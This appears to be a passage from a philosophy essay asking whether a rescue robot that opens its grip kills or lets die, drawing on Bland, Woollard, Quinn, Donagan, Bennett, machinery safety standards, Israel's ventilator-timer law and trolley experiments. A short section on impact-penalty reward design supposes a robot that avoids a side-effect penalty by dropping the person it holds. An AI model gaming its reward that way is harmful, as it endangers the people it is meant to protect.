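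English judges faced a similar question about Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state and was fed through a tube. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*, reported in 1993, the Law Lords authorised the removal of the tube, and Bland died. According to Persson and Savulescu, the judges regarded removing the tube as letting him die.

Persson and Savulescu disagree, because removing the tube caused a change that led to his death. They say that letting a bag of nutrition run out without replacing it would have been letting him die. They argue that if the judges had accepted that removing the tube caused his death, the judges would have had to explain how this differed from active euthanasia, which they would have held to be illegal.

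McMahan's account supports the judges' classification. Bland's doctors were providing his food, the feeding needed continuing resources from the hospital, and the doctors who removed the tube were acting for the provider. Taking out the tube and not replacing the bag would therefore be two ways of stopping the same aid. This seems plausible, since it would be strange if a doctor could avoid causing a death merely by waiting for the bag to empty. But Persson and Savulescu could say that both methods are permissible and that only one is letting die.

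The robot's corresponding choice is between opening its powered grip and letting its battery run down. The *Bland* judgment suggests that a withdrawal can be letting die even when it takes an action, but not that dropping someone would be acceptable. The judges allowed feeding to be withdrawn because it could not improve Bland's condition and was invasive and undignified. The robot's grip, by contrast, gives a healthy person 3 m up everything they need to survive until the robot can lower them.

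### Malice and ownership

Rickless counts every removal of a barrier to an existing threat as allowing harm, so he rejects McMahan's verdict on the enemy in Burning Building. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passer-by moved the firefighter's net away from one person to save five others, Rickless would say the passer-by only allowed the one to die. He would presumably say the same of a stranger who took control of the robot and made it drop one person so that it could catch five.

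Malice probably affects how readily we call someone a killer, and the enemy is an extreme case. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard's survey, gives two cases in which the motive is the same. In both, a man moves a net from beneath a jumper to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. The net is his own in the first case and the jumper's in the second. Woollard thinks he permissibly allows harm in the first case and impermissibly does harm in the second.

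These cases show that malice can't explain the whole difference, but the man who uses the jumper's net also takes someone else's property, which complicates the comparison. Someone who shares Rickless's view could say that the man allows the jumper to die in both cases, and that the second is worse because he deprives the jumper of a net the jumper had a right to use.

Woollard's own account builds ownership into the distinction between doing and allowing. As the encyclopedia explains, she separates substantial facts, such as a push, which can form part of the sequence leading to a harm, from non-substantial facts, which are normally only conditions for it. An agent does harm if an unbroken sequence of substantial facts connects the agent's behaviour to the harm. The absence of a barrier is normally non-substantial, but if the barrier belonged to the victim, Woollard counts its absence as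 substantial, so removing it is doing harm.

She justifies this exception by arguing that our bodies and possessions are truly ours only if other people are not free to interfere with them in harmful ways and we do not always have to use them for other people's benefit. A rule against taking the jumper's net protects the jumper from interference, while people who may move their own net do not have to leave it in place just because the jumper needs it.

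When a human rescuer lets go of someone, the barrier removed is clearly the rescuer's, because the rescuer's hands belong to the rescuer. The robot doesn't own anything and is itself somebody's property. Its gripper belongs to it in the sense of being part of it. But Woollard's argument is about what people may control, and the robot has no claim to control the gripper just because the gripper is bolted to it.

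If a hospital's robot catches a stranger who has fallen from a roof, the obvious owner of the grip is the hospital, not the stranger. Releasing the stranger on the hospital's instructions would then be like moving one's own net, and so would count as allowing harm. A release caused by a software fault is harder to classify, because the hospital has not decided to withdraw its support and nobody has interfered with its robot. The closest comparison may be a respirator that breaks down, where we would ask whether the hospital had maintained it properly.

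An operator controls the robot's grip but does not own the robot. On McMahan's account, the answer depends on whether the operator acts for the hospital or for himself. An operator who opens the grip under hospital policy withdraws the hospital's aid. One who opens it to settle a private quarrel is more like the enemy who removes the net, even though the hospital gave him the password.

The grip might also belong to the person it is holding, at least for a time. Suppose someone hires the robot until 5 pm to stand below while they practise climbing and catch them if they slip. If the right to use the grip is enough to make it theirs, then dropping them before then removes their own barrier and does harm. Dropping a stranger who had hired nothing would only allow them to fall, even if the two falls were physically identical, so the distinction would depend on who owns the grip.

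The hire also ends at some point. Suppose it ends at 5.00, and the climber slips at 4.59 and is still in the robot's grip at 5.01. Under the terms of the hire, the grip is no longer theirs. It would be absurd if letting go counted as doing harm just before 5.00 and allowing harm just after. A sensible reply is that anyone who hires a robot to catch them also has a right to be set down safely, so their claim to the grip lasts until they are on the ground. But then whose grip it is depends on what the hospital owes the climber. Woollard can accept this, since her account relies on moral claims about ownership. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants a morally neutral test of killing, as McMahan did.

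### A third category

Other philosophers think that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. The encyclopedia describes three versions of this view. Matthew Hanser calls the third category preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm if the resources the victim needs belong to the agent, and worse if they don't. In the robot case, his view has much the same moral consequences as McMahan's. A hospital that withdraws its own robot from someone it caught needs no more justification than it would for not catching them, but the stranger with the password needs more.

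Timothy Hall calls such cases denials of resources. He argues that they have nothing significant in common with allowing harm by failing to act. He also argues that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of an ordinary push or an ordinary failure to help. In his view, the constraint against doing harm comes from personal rights that exist before any political arrangement, but the rules about denying resources do not. This suggests that different societies could reasonably make different laws about who may open a rescue robot's grip, but would not have the same freedom to decide who may push people off roofs.

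Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call this category "enabling harm". Here the agent does something relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process connects the action to the harm. They say we can morally expect an agent to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. Barry also helped gather survey evidence that people treat removing a barrier as a separate category.

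Barry and Øverland's ordering is useful if holding on would damage the robot. Suppose that supporting a caught person until help arrives will burn out an expensive motor. The hospital might be entitled to protect the motor by not having the robot catch the person, but not by having it let go. It would have to accept a still greater loss to avoid having the robot throw someone to the ground. Unlike McMahan's account, the ordering explains why dropping someone after catching them can be worse than never catching them, even when the one who lets go was providing the support.

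Whether the release fits their definition of enabling depends on what makes a causal process complete. If Skow's unbroken chain of events is enough, the release might count as doing harm. If the process must transfer energy to the victim, opening the grip only enables the fall. By that standard, however, shooting someone with an ordinary gun would also only enable their death.

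## Whether it matters that a motor command opens the grip

Opening the grip differs from letting the battery run down on Persson and Savulescu's view, but not on McMahan's. Engineers decide which of these a robot can do when they choose whether its grip opens on a command or when something stops, such as its power supply. If the difference between acting and not acting determines whether the robot has killed the person, the choice of gripper may determine it too.

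### How each grip lets go

In a powered grip, current drives a motor that presses the fingers together. When the current stops, the force disappears almost at once, and a spring or the person's weight pushes the fingers apart. In a locking grip, the motor closes the fingers and a mechanism then keeps them closed. The mechanism might be a worm gear, which the motor can turn but a load on the fingers can't. The fingers stay closed when the current stops, so the controller has to run the motor in reverse to release the person.

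Releasing a powered grip can require an action, as releasing a locking grip does, because a computer seldom stops a current by doing nothing. The controller usually sends a number to a motor drive, the circuit that supplies the current, and the drive may keep to that number until it receives another. To let go, the controller then has to send a command for zero torque, even though no motor pushes the fingers open. Other drives cut the torque unless a new message arrives every tenth of a second, say, so that a frozen controller can't leave a motor running. With such a drive, the controller can release someone by sending nothing.

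| Grip | How the controller lets go | If the controller freezes | If the power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking | Sends a command that drives the fingers open | Keeps holding | Keeps holding |
| Powered, with a drive that keeps its last setting | Sends a command for zero torque | Keeps holding | Opens |
| Powered, with a hold that lapses unless renewed | Sends nothing | Opens | Opens |

An emergency stop can also open a powered grip. Suppose a nurse sees the robot's free arm swinging towards a colleague and hits a button that cuts all power to the motors. The robot drops the patient it was holding, though its controller is still commanding it to hold. With a locking grip, the same button would have left the patient hanging safely.

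### What safety standards require

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. If the grip needs power to stay closed, a category 0 stop drops the person at once, and a category 1 stop drops them slightly later unless the robot lowers them first.

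European machinery law has long required that a power failure not make a machine drop an ordinary load it is holding. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the directive that contained this rule. According to a summary of the changes by CEN, the European standards body, the requirement now also applies when a communication network connection fails, which matters for any grip that opens when messages stop arriving.

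The standards for industrial robots treat stopping and letting go as separate problems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s final draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024) has separate clauses on holding position, loss of power, three kinds of stop, and end-effectors, which include grippers. The European edition of the finished standard (ISO, 2025) matches the legal requirement on power failure to several clauses, including those on power loss, stopping and end-effectors. The revised standards also call for a safety function for a normal stop, such as one at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, this stop should not unintentionally release the load, and having it should reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

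These rules favour a grip that stays closed when something fails, but they are not rules about holding people. The companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes "lifting or transporting people". An older standard, ISO's *Robotics and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that carry people. But a draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for transporting people, and an ISO working draft of a standard common to industrial and service robots also omits lifting people. The designer of the robot in our case can borrow the principle that a fault should not drop the load, but would have to look elsewhere for rules on when to release a person.

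### Swapping one grip for the other

Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's locking grip with a powered one that lets go unless its hold is renewed. On the following argument, this change can't turn a killing into a letting die. The argument is constructed for the robot's case. Quinn, Donagan and Bennett don't make it, although Foot's remark about a respirator that someone has to turn on every morning suggests the same conclusion.

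1. Two robots run the same program, have the same information about the drop and reach the same decision to stop holding a person. Both people fall and die in the same way.
2. The robots differ only in their grips. One lets go by sending a command to open, and the other by ceasing to renew its hold.
3. If an agent kills by acting and lets die by not acting, the robot with the locking grip kills and the robot with the powered grip lets die.
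4. If killing is harder to justify than letting die, the release from the locking grip needs a stronger justification.
5. But a choice of hardware, which an engineer might make to save weight or money, can't by itself make one release harder to justify than the other.

It follows that either the action test is wrong or killing is not always harder to justify than letting die. We can't tell which from the argument. Defenders of the doctrine will want to give up the test, while someone like Bennett is willing to give up the doctrine.

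One reply is that the choice of hardware does matter, because it decides what happens in a fault. If the power failed during one lift in 10,000, a hospital that made 10,000 lifts a year would drop about one patient a year with powered grips and none with locking grips. But a locking grip may not release someone in a fire. These are good reasons to care which grip the hospital buys, and to blame it for buying the wrong one. In the swapping argument, though, neither robot has a fault. Similarly, a safety catch makes a gun less likely to go off by accident, but someone who takes the catch off and shoots has done the same thing as someone who shoots a gun without one.

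Another reply is that deciding not to renew the hold is itself an action, so both robots act. This removes the difference between the grips, but if a decision is enough for an action, the action test also wrongly implies that a bystander who decides not to throw a rope to a drowning man kills him.

A better reply attacks the fifth premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Quinn that differ only in what is wired to a bomb, and this change of hardware does seem to matter. In one, the bomb will explode and kill Bill once falling dust completes its circuit, which will happen unless Henry moves. In the other, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. Suppose Henry can save five other people by staying still in the dust case, or by moving in the detector case. Quinn thinks Henry may stay still and let the dust settle, but may not move and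 trigger the detector.

But changing the trigger also changes what Bill needs from Henry. With the dust, Bill will die unless Henry does something for him, whereas with the detector he is safe as long as Henry leaves things alone. A person held 3 m up by a robot depends on it whichever grip it has. Someone could insist that a person in a locking grip needs only to be left alone, which makes them more like Bill with the detector. McMahan would answer that the robot is still lending them its arm. The fifth premise is therefore plausible but open to dispute, which is a reason to look for a version of the action test that avoids the problem.

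### Quinn and the most direct contribution

Quinn's version of the doctrine depends on whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. A contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* applies this to the mountain rescuer who drives past the trapped man. Her driving is an action, but it helps to explain his death only because it explains why she didn't free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore her failure to free him, so she allows his death.

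On this test, a robot that sends a command to drive its fingers open seems to do harm, and one that stops renewing its hold seems to allow it. The command for zero torque is harder to classify, because it explains the fall only by explaining why the drive stopped supplying current, and that sounds like an inaction.

But if this reasoning works for the powered grip, it also works for the locking grip. The command to open explains the fall only by explaining why the robot was no longer holding the person, and not holding someone is also an inaction. The robot's fingers are part of the robot, so their no longer holding anyone is a fact about the robot. An enemy who takes away a firefighter's net can't make the same argument, because the missing net isn't a fact about his own body. Quinn would presumably reject this result, since Woollard's survey takes his account to imply that actively removing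 a barrier is always doing harm. Quinn says that some withdrawals of support may need "special amendments", but according to Woollard he never explains them.

Quinn makes one exception to the action test, which bears directly on the powered grip. You are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, although you do nothing, because the train acts as your agent in taking you where you want to go. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would not have killed the person.

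Suppose a robot with a powered grip lets its hold lapse because it needs the hand to catch two other people. The opening of the fingers serves the robot's purpose, much as the motion of the train serves yours, so on Quinn's account the robot seems to kill the person it was holding. If it lets the hold lapse only to save its battery, and nothing in its program would make it resist a technician who plugged in another power supply, it seems to let the person die. The purpose of the release would then matter more than the type of grip. This partly answers the swapping argument, since two robots that free a hand for the same reason would both kill. But the argument still applies when both are saving their batteries, because only the one with the locking grip kills.

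Quinn also leaves "action" and "inaction" largely unexplained. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, asks why "not pushing a vehicle" isn't a kind of action. If it were, someone who pushed the vehicle off a cliff would have caused the disaster by failing to perform that action. That is absurd, so Quinn needs a principle that rules it out.

Woollard suggests adapting the counterfactual tests to ask whether the fact about the agent's behaviour would still have been true if the agent had not existed, rather than whether the harm would still have happened. If an assassin did not exist, it would be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. It would still be true that he didn't stop another assassin, so not stopping him is an inaction. By this standard, sending a command to open the grip or to set its torque to zero is an action, and failing to renew the hold is an inaction.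 But "the robot is not holding the person" would also be true if the robot did not exist, so that counts as an inaction however the grip works. The test therefore gives a clear answer only once we have decided which fact contributes most directly to the harm, and that is in doubt when a robot lets go with its own hand.

### Suspending the agent

Donagan's test compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had lost all power to act. Bennett illustrates it with three ways a woman's head might move. If a brick hits it, her agency isn't involved. If she nods, she intervenes in the course of nature. If she feels a sneeze coming that she could suppress, and decides to let it happen, she exercises her agency but abstains from intervening. On Donagan's account, people do what results from their interventions and allow what happens when they abstain.

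We can apply this to the robot by supposing that its controller freezes just before the release. A locking grip would stay closed, so opening it is an intervention and the robot does harm. A hold that must be renewed would lapse, so a robot that stops renewing it abstains and only allows the fall. If the drive keeps its last setting, the powered grip would go on holding, so the command for zero torque is an intervention, like the command to open. Donagan's test thus makes precise the idea that defaults matter. It also leads to the result that the swapping argument is directed against.

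Human hands relax when a person faints, so they are like a robot grip that opens when the robot stops maintaining it. If a man lifts a child over a balcony rail and lets go, Donagan's test implies that he only allowed the fall, which nobody would accept. To avoid this result, we would have to start from before the lift, as with the tests that imagine the agent absent, but Donagan's test doesn't include that rule.

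The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample by Bennett to Donagan's account. An alarm will sound if Henry pushes a button, which takes a fairly specific movement. He is about to have a muscular spasm that would jerk his hand onto the button, and he just manages to control it. If he had lost the power to act, the alarm would have gone off, so on Donagan's account he made it stay silent, but intuitively he merely refrained from setting it off.

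A robot can also have spasms. Suppose a software fault is about to swing an idle robot's arm out over a stairwell, where it would happen to catch someone who is falling. The controller detects the fault and keeps the arm still, and the person dies. The robot seems only to have failed to catch them, but Donagan's test implies that it made them die, because they would have survived if its controller had been frozen.

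Spasms can also produce the opposite error. Bennett describes a man who feels the onset of a spasm that will make him shove a vehicle off a cliff. He could suppress it but chooses not to, and his body pushes the vehicle over. On Donagan's account, the man merely allowed the vehicle to roll, and Bennett suspects few people would be comfortable saying so. Bennett admits that testing an account of human agency on twitches may seem grotesque, but he needs them to separate Donagan's test from his own, since the two usually give the same answer.

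### Counting the ways to behave

Bennett's own test depends on how many of the agent's options would have led to the harm. He represents each way the agent could have moved at the time as a point in a square, and draws a line between the movements that would have led to the harm and those that would not. If only a tiny part of the square is on the harmful side, the agent's relevance to the harm is positive, which corresponds roughly to doing. If nearly all of the square is on that side, the agent's relevance is negative, which corresponds roughly to allowing. For example, very few of the movements open to you would drown a stranger, but almost all of them would fail to rescue one who was already drowning.

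Suppose that the controller of a powered grip can set any current from 0 to 10 A, and that holding a 70 kg person takes at least 8 A. Any setting below 8 A, or 80% of the range, would drop them. Since most settings lead to the fall, the release looks like letting die. A locking grip might accept 256 commands, of which only one, or about 0.4%, opens the fingers, so sending that command looks like killing.

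The result for the powered grip depends on the person's weight and the drive's maximum current, which seem morally irrelevant. If the current needed is proportional to weight, a child of 17.5 kg needs 2 A, so only 20% of the settings would drop them. Dropping the child would then resemble killing, while dropping the adult would resemble letting die. With a drive that can supply 40 A, dropping the adult would also resemble killing, since 8/40 is 20%, so a hospital could improve its legal position by buying weaker motors.

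The 80% figure depends on how we measure the range. We can't count the settings, because there are infinitely many both below and above 8 A. Amperes seem a natural measure, but we could also use the heat the motor gives off, which rises with the square of the current. The settings that drop the adult then take up 8²/10² = 64% of the range. Or we could measure how far the fingers open. If they can open by 100 mm and the person slips out after 5 mm, the positions that drop the person take up 95% of the range with either grip. So a robot with the locking grip kills the person if we measure the range of commands, but lets them die if we measure the range of positions.

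Bennett gives two descriptions of movement equal shares of the square if they are equally specific, for instance if each fixes the direction to within 1.5 degrees and both fix the speed equally precisely. He says this works for movement because we have objective measures of space and time, but wouldn't work for colours, since nobody can say whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". He would therefore probably favour measuring the movement of the fingers. He also says his question has no answer unless one part of the square is far larger than the other. An 80% share probably isn't enough, so strictly the test may not classify the release from the powered grip.

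Bennett also considered measuring the square by how probable or how difficult each option is, but couldn't make either measure work satisfactorily. Measuring by probability would reverse the verdict on the powered grip, because a properly working controller almost always supplies enough current to hold the person, however wide the range of settings that would drop them. Bennett concedes that his own measure leaves out behaviour that isn't movement, such as directing one's thoughts, but he thinks this matters little in practice because such behaviour plays a small part in human life. The omission matters more for a robot, which can let go of someone by not sending a message while every part of it is at rest.

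Bennett wouldn't be troubled if his test made the difference between killing and letting die depend on the robot's motors, because he thinks that difference has no moral weight. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* sets out the argument. Doing harm corresponds to a case where few of the ways one could have moved would have led to the harm. Allowing harm corresponds to a case where most of them would have. Other things being equal, the "few" case is no worse than the "most" case, so doing harm is no worse than allowing it. The claim that the "few" case is no worse is hard to deny, and the 40 A drive illustrates it well. The correspondence is doubtful, and if Bennett is wrong about what doing harm is, his argument shows only that the number of options doesn't matter.

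In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett partly concedes that his account is incomplete. He concludes that he and Donagan are each partly right, and that we use the word "allow" confidently only when both their tests support it. In his earlier lectures, he had counted cutting a climber's rope as both killing him and letting him die. That overlap would explain why "letting go" sounds right for the robot even to people who are sure that it killed someone.

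### Keeping still

Bennett's test also makes Henry positively relevant to Bill's death if he stays still in the dust case, because nearly every movement he could make would save Bill. Most people think he only lets Bill die. In the motion detector case, nearly every movement would kill Bill, so if Henry waves an arm he is only negatively relevant, although he seems plainly to have killed Bill.

Bennett defends his verdict on the dust by suggesting that we think of staying still as allowing because it normally has the same result as almost any other behaviour, and it takes some ingenuity to construct a case where it doesn't. He then asks us to imagine that Henry wants the explosion and has to sweat and strain to keep still. Henry's stillness then feels more like doing something, while giving up and letting his body shift feels more like allowing.

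A robot often has to work to keep still. One that holds someone at arm's length in a powered grip has to keep correcting its motors, and it sags if they lose power. So we shouldn't assume that a motionless robot is doing nothing. But a robot with locked joints and a locking grip can keep still without any work.

The man who sits motionless on a woman's chest while she suffocates shows why this matters. Suppose a gripper has closed too tightly round a patient's ribs and the controller leaves it there. With a locking grip, the robot doesn't have to send any command, and the patient would still suffocate if the controller froze, so on Donagan's test the robot allows the death. With a powered grip, which lapses unless the controller renews it, the patient would be free within a tenth of a second if the controller froze, so the robot does harm by renewing it. For a fall, the verdicts were reversed.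 A manufacturer that wanted to avoid being accused of killing would therefore want a powered grip in case of falls and a locking grip in case of crushing.

Bennett's test does better here if we count finger movements. Most ways of moving the fingers would let the patient breathe, so crushing the patient is positive with either grip, which fits the intuition that the man on the woman's chest kills her. But dropping someone is negative with either grip, even if the robot lifted them from the floor a moment earlier. The hardware no longer makes a difference, though the test still gives the wrong answer about the Lifted case.

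### What counts as doing nothing for a machine

AI researchers trying to prevent a system from causing unwanted side effects face the same difficulty. One of their methods compares the world with how it would have been if the system had done nothing, called the inaction baseline, and penalises the system for the difference. To use this method, they have to specify a null action that counts as doing nothing.

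In a simple version, the robot's score is r − βd, where r is its reward for the task, β is the weight given to side effects, and d is 0 if the person ends up in the same condition as they would have after the null action and 1 otherwise. If the null action for a locking grip is to send no command, the person would stay up, so the robot loses β for dropping them and nothing for holding on. If the null action for a powered grip is zero current, the person would fall, so the robot loses β for holding on and can avoid the penalty by letting go.

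The programmer could define the null action for the powered grip as repeating the last setting, which would again penalise the robot for dropping the person. But then, if the robot had just commanded its arm to swing sideways, its null action would be to keep swinging. A safer null action would be to gently lower anyone it is holding to the floor. That is hardly inaction, though, and the programmer would be choosing it because a careful robot ought to do it. The baseline would then contain a judgment about how the robot should behave, so it couldn't be used to work out from scratch whether letting go is harmful.

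Donagan's test also needs a null action. Bennett calls it the abstention point, the one way of behaving that leaves everything as it would have been if the agent had been "asleep or on autopilot". Being asleep and being on autopilot may amount to much the same for a human being, but a robot that is asleep may drop the person, while one on autopilot may keep holding them. Someone has to decide which of these counts as the robot doing nothing, because the laws of physics don't determine it.

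### Ventilators on timers

Israeli legislators tried to apply the difference between ending a support and not renewing it. They understood Jewish law to forbid actively ending a life, so they wanted a way for a ventilator to stop without anyone having to switch it off. The State of Israel's *Dying Patient Law* (2005) aims to balance the sanctity of life, the patient's autonomy and the quality of life. *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) stresses that religion and politics helped shape the law.

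Their solution was a timer. As BioEdge's *Israel's Countdown to Death for the Terminally Ill* describes it, the timer would run for 24 hours at a time and give a signal after 12 hours as a reminder to reset it. The staff would normally reset it, but if the patient had met the law's conditions, including consent, they would not, and the ventilator would turn itself off. The Washington Times (2005) compared the device to the Sabbath clocks that turn lights on and off so that Orthodox Jews don't have to touch a switch.

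In effect, the timer turns an ordinary ventilator into a grip that lapses unless renewed. All three tests seem to give the result that the legislators wanted. The staff's most direct contribution is a failure to reset the timer, the ventilator would have stopped if they had all lost the power to act, and nearly anything else they could have done would have led to the same outcome. The swapping argument applies as well. Two patients could be equally ill and make the same request, and differ only in whether their ventilator has a timer. Under the law, treatment decisions must rest exclusively on the patient's medical condition, wishes and degree of suffering, which do not include the presence of a timer.

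The timer still has benefits. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) report studies in which physicians distinguish withholding ventilation from withdrawing it, which reflects the moral and emotional difficulty they have with requests to withdraw. A timer could spare them some of this difficulty. It also gives everyone 12 hours' warning and makes them consider every day whether the treatment should go on. These benefits come from a well-designed procedure and don't depend on whether the death is a letting die. A robot's hold that lapsed every tenth of a second would have none of them, because the controller would renew it 864,000 times a day without anyone reconsidering whether it should continue.

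The timers seem never to have come into regular use. Several years after the law took effect, The Jerusalem Post's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* reported that engineers at Sheba Medical Center had developed them but that technical problems had delayed them. Charles Sprung, a doctor involved in the work, couldn't predict when they would be ready and was disappointed that the law had not been put into practice. He also said that some dying patients might go on living with the ventilator off, though nobody could hope for that after a release 3 m above a hard floor.

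The delay mattered because the law gave patients no other way to come off a ventilator. *End-of-Life Care in Israel*, a critical study of the law, objects that even a competent patient's request to withdraw artificial respiration may not be respected under it, although earlier case law had recognised such rights. A patient already on a continuous ventilator could therefore have to stay on it because there was no working timer.

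## How people judge such cases in experiments

Philosophers often defend an account of killing by reporting what most people would say about a case. Bennett, for example, reported that most people would say John "lets" a vehicle go over a cliff when he kicks away the rock that would have stopped it. Researchers have since asked 180 people about versions of that case, and their answers depended heavily on what John knew.

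No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge a robot that lets go of someone it is holding. The closest experiments use rolling carts, trapdoors and ventilators, and each resembles that case in only some respects.

### Moving the rock out of the way

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, adapted Bennett's cases so that each ends with a cart injuring a man called Tom. In three of the cases, John either pushes the cart down a hill, fails to put a rock in its path, or removes a rock that would have stopped it. In a fourth, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. Each case has one version in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and another in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

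In the first experiment, 240 American users of MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one version and chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, another 240 could also choose "enabling harm". Thirty people read each version.

| What John does | Does he know? | "Doing", with two options | "Doing", with three | "Allowing", with three | "Enabling", with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
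| Pushes the cart | Yes | 83% | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Pushes the cart | No | 57% | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Removes the rock | Yes | 63% | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Removes the rock | No | 20% | 13% | 23% | 63% |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 60% | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Blocks Tom's escape | No | 40% | 7% | 17% | 77% |
| Leaves the rock where it is | Yes | 10% | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| Leaves the rock where it is | No | 7% | 3% | 80% | 17% |

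When John didn't know about the cart, 80% of people said he allowed the harm, which matches Bennett's report. But when he knew, most people said he did the harm.

Barry and colleagues conclude that removing a barrier belongs to a third category, enabling harm. Their evidence is weakest in the version most like a deliberate release. When John knowingly removed the rock, 11 people chose "enabling", 10 chose "doing" and 9 chose "allowing", which looks more like disagreement than agreement on a third category. Across both versions, people chose "enabling" more often for removing the rock than for pushing the cart, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). More than half also chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there. Some people may therefore have picked the word because it sounds less harsh than "doing".

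A third experiment asked 240 new participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that John should compensate Tom. When John knew, agreement was 5.87 for removing the rock, close to the 6.17 for pushing the cart and well above the 4.27 for leaving the rock alone. When he didn't know, agreement was 2.50 for removing the rock, close to the 2.63 for leaving it alone and well below the 4.87 for pushing the cart. By analogy, people might hold a hospital to account almost as much if its robot deliberately let go of a patient as if it threw the patient down, but much less if the robot's sensors had not detected that it was holding anyone.

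The analogy is imperfect in three ways. The cart is already rolling, so the experiments are relevant to the Caught case but provide little evidence about the Lifted case. McMahan's account depends on who provided the support, but the rock isn't part of John's body, and nothing suggests that he put it there. John also removes the rock before the cart reaches it, so in Skow's terms he blocks a prevention, while a robot that lets go interrupts one. If Skow is right about how we think of causes, people should be more willing to say "doing" about the robot than about John.

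A theory of how people use causal words gives some reason to expect them to say that the robot "enabled" the death rather than "caused" it. Barry and colleagues describe Phillip Wolff's proposal that we say "cause" when a force pushes an object towards a result it was not already tending towards, and "enable" when the force pushes the object the way it was already tending. Wolff tested this with computer animations of a boat and a bank of fans. A person in the robot's grip already tends to fall, which fits "enable". But letting go only removes the force holding the person up and doesn't add a downward push, so it doesn't fit either pattern exactly.

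### Pushing a man and dropping him

The situations in the trapdoor experiments are physically more like letting go of someone. For *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues asked people in public places in New York and Boston about a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. A bystander called Joe can save the five only by making another man fall from a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Each participant read about one way of doing this and rated how morally acceptable it was on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

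| How Joe makes the man fall | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the man | 160 | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch some distance away | 82 | 5.02 |

Neither touching the man nor standing near him made a significant difference to participants' judgments. Their judgments did differ between the pole and the nearby switch, a difference Greene and colleagues attribute to personal force. An agent uses personal force when the agent's own muscles produce the force that directly affects the victim. Pushing someone with a rigid pole therefore involves personal force, but releasing a lever to drop a weight on them doesn't, because gravity produces the force that reaches them. The main results also held for participants' yes-or-no answers.

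A smaller online experiment with 91 people found the same pattern. In its scenario, five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them only if it sheds a passenger who can't swim. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "permissible", pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar scored 2.33. Accelerating so that he tumbled off the back scored 3.30.

A robot's motors play the part of muscles. If it throws someone to the ground, its motors supply the force that acts on them, but if it opens its grip, gravity does. So we should expect people to judge the release less harshly than the throw. This doesn't show that they would call the release letting die, because Greene and colleagues asked only whether Joe's action was acceptable. Someone could think that both the push and the trapdoor kill the man and still find the trapdoor more acceptable. The trapdoor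 ratings were also fairly low. Greene and colleagues speculate that people saw dropping the man onto the tracks as a further intentional harm, and people might see a robot opening its grip the same way.

Personal force seems to matter only when the agent harms someone on purpose. In another experiment, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and a man is in his way. If Joe pushed the man off to get past, the average rating was 4.98, but if he ran and collided with the man, knocking him off, it was 6.25. Two other cases, in which Joe diverted the trolley without using personal force, scored about 5.9. A robot that drops one person to free an arm for two others opens its fingers on purpose but doesn't push anyone, so these results suggest that people would be fairly tolerant of it.

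It isn't clear how much weight such tolerance deserves. Cushman and Greene (2011) observe that people tend to regard physical force as morally irrelevant, even though it influences their judgments. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, imagines a friend calling from beside the tracks to ask for moral advice. You probably wouldn't tell him that the answer depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch.

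Greene also admits that personal force doesn't explain everything. People recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than pushing. He favours a theory that some kinds of action come to feel bad because they have led to bad outcomes in the past, and still feel bad when we know they are harmless this time. Letting go of someone high above the ground might feel bad for the same reason, whether or not we think gravity is what kills them.

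Later work has tested how widely these patterns hold. Bago and colleagues repeated the trolley and speedboat comparisons, with 7,744 people in the study of personal force before any exclusions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that in all 45 countries people were readier to sacrifice someone by diverting the trolley than by pushing him off the footbridge. These two cases differ in more than the use of force, because only the footbridge case uses the man's body to stop the trolley. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports a similar study of 42 countries. People everywhere ranked three dilemmas in the same order, but those in Eastern countries found the sacrifice less acceptable than those in Western countries. A survey in one country might therefore show whether people think a throw is worse than a release, but not how many people elsewhere would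 accept the release.

### When disapproval decides the description

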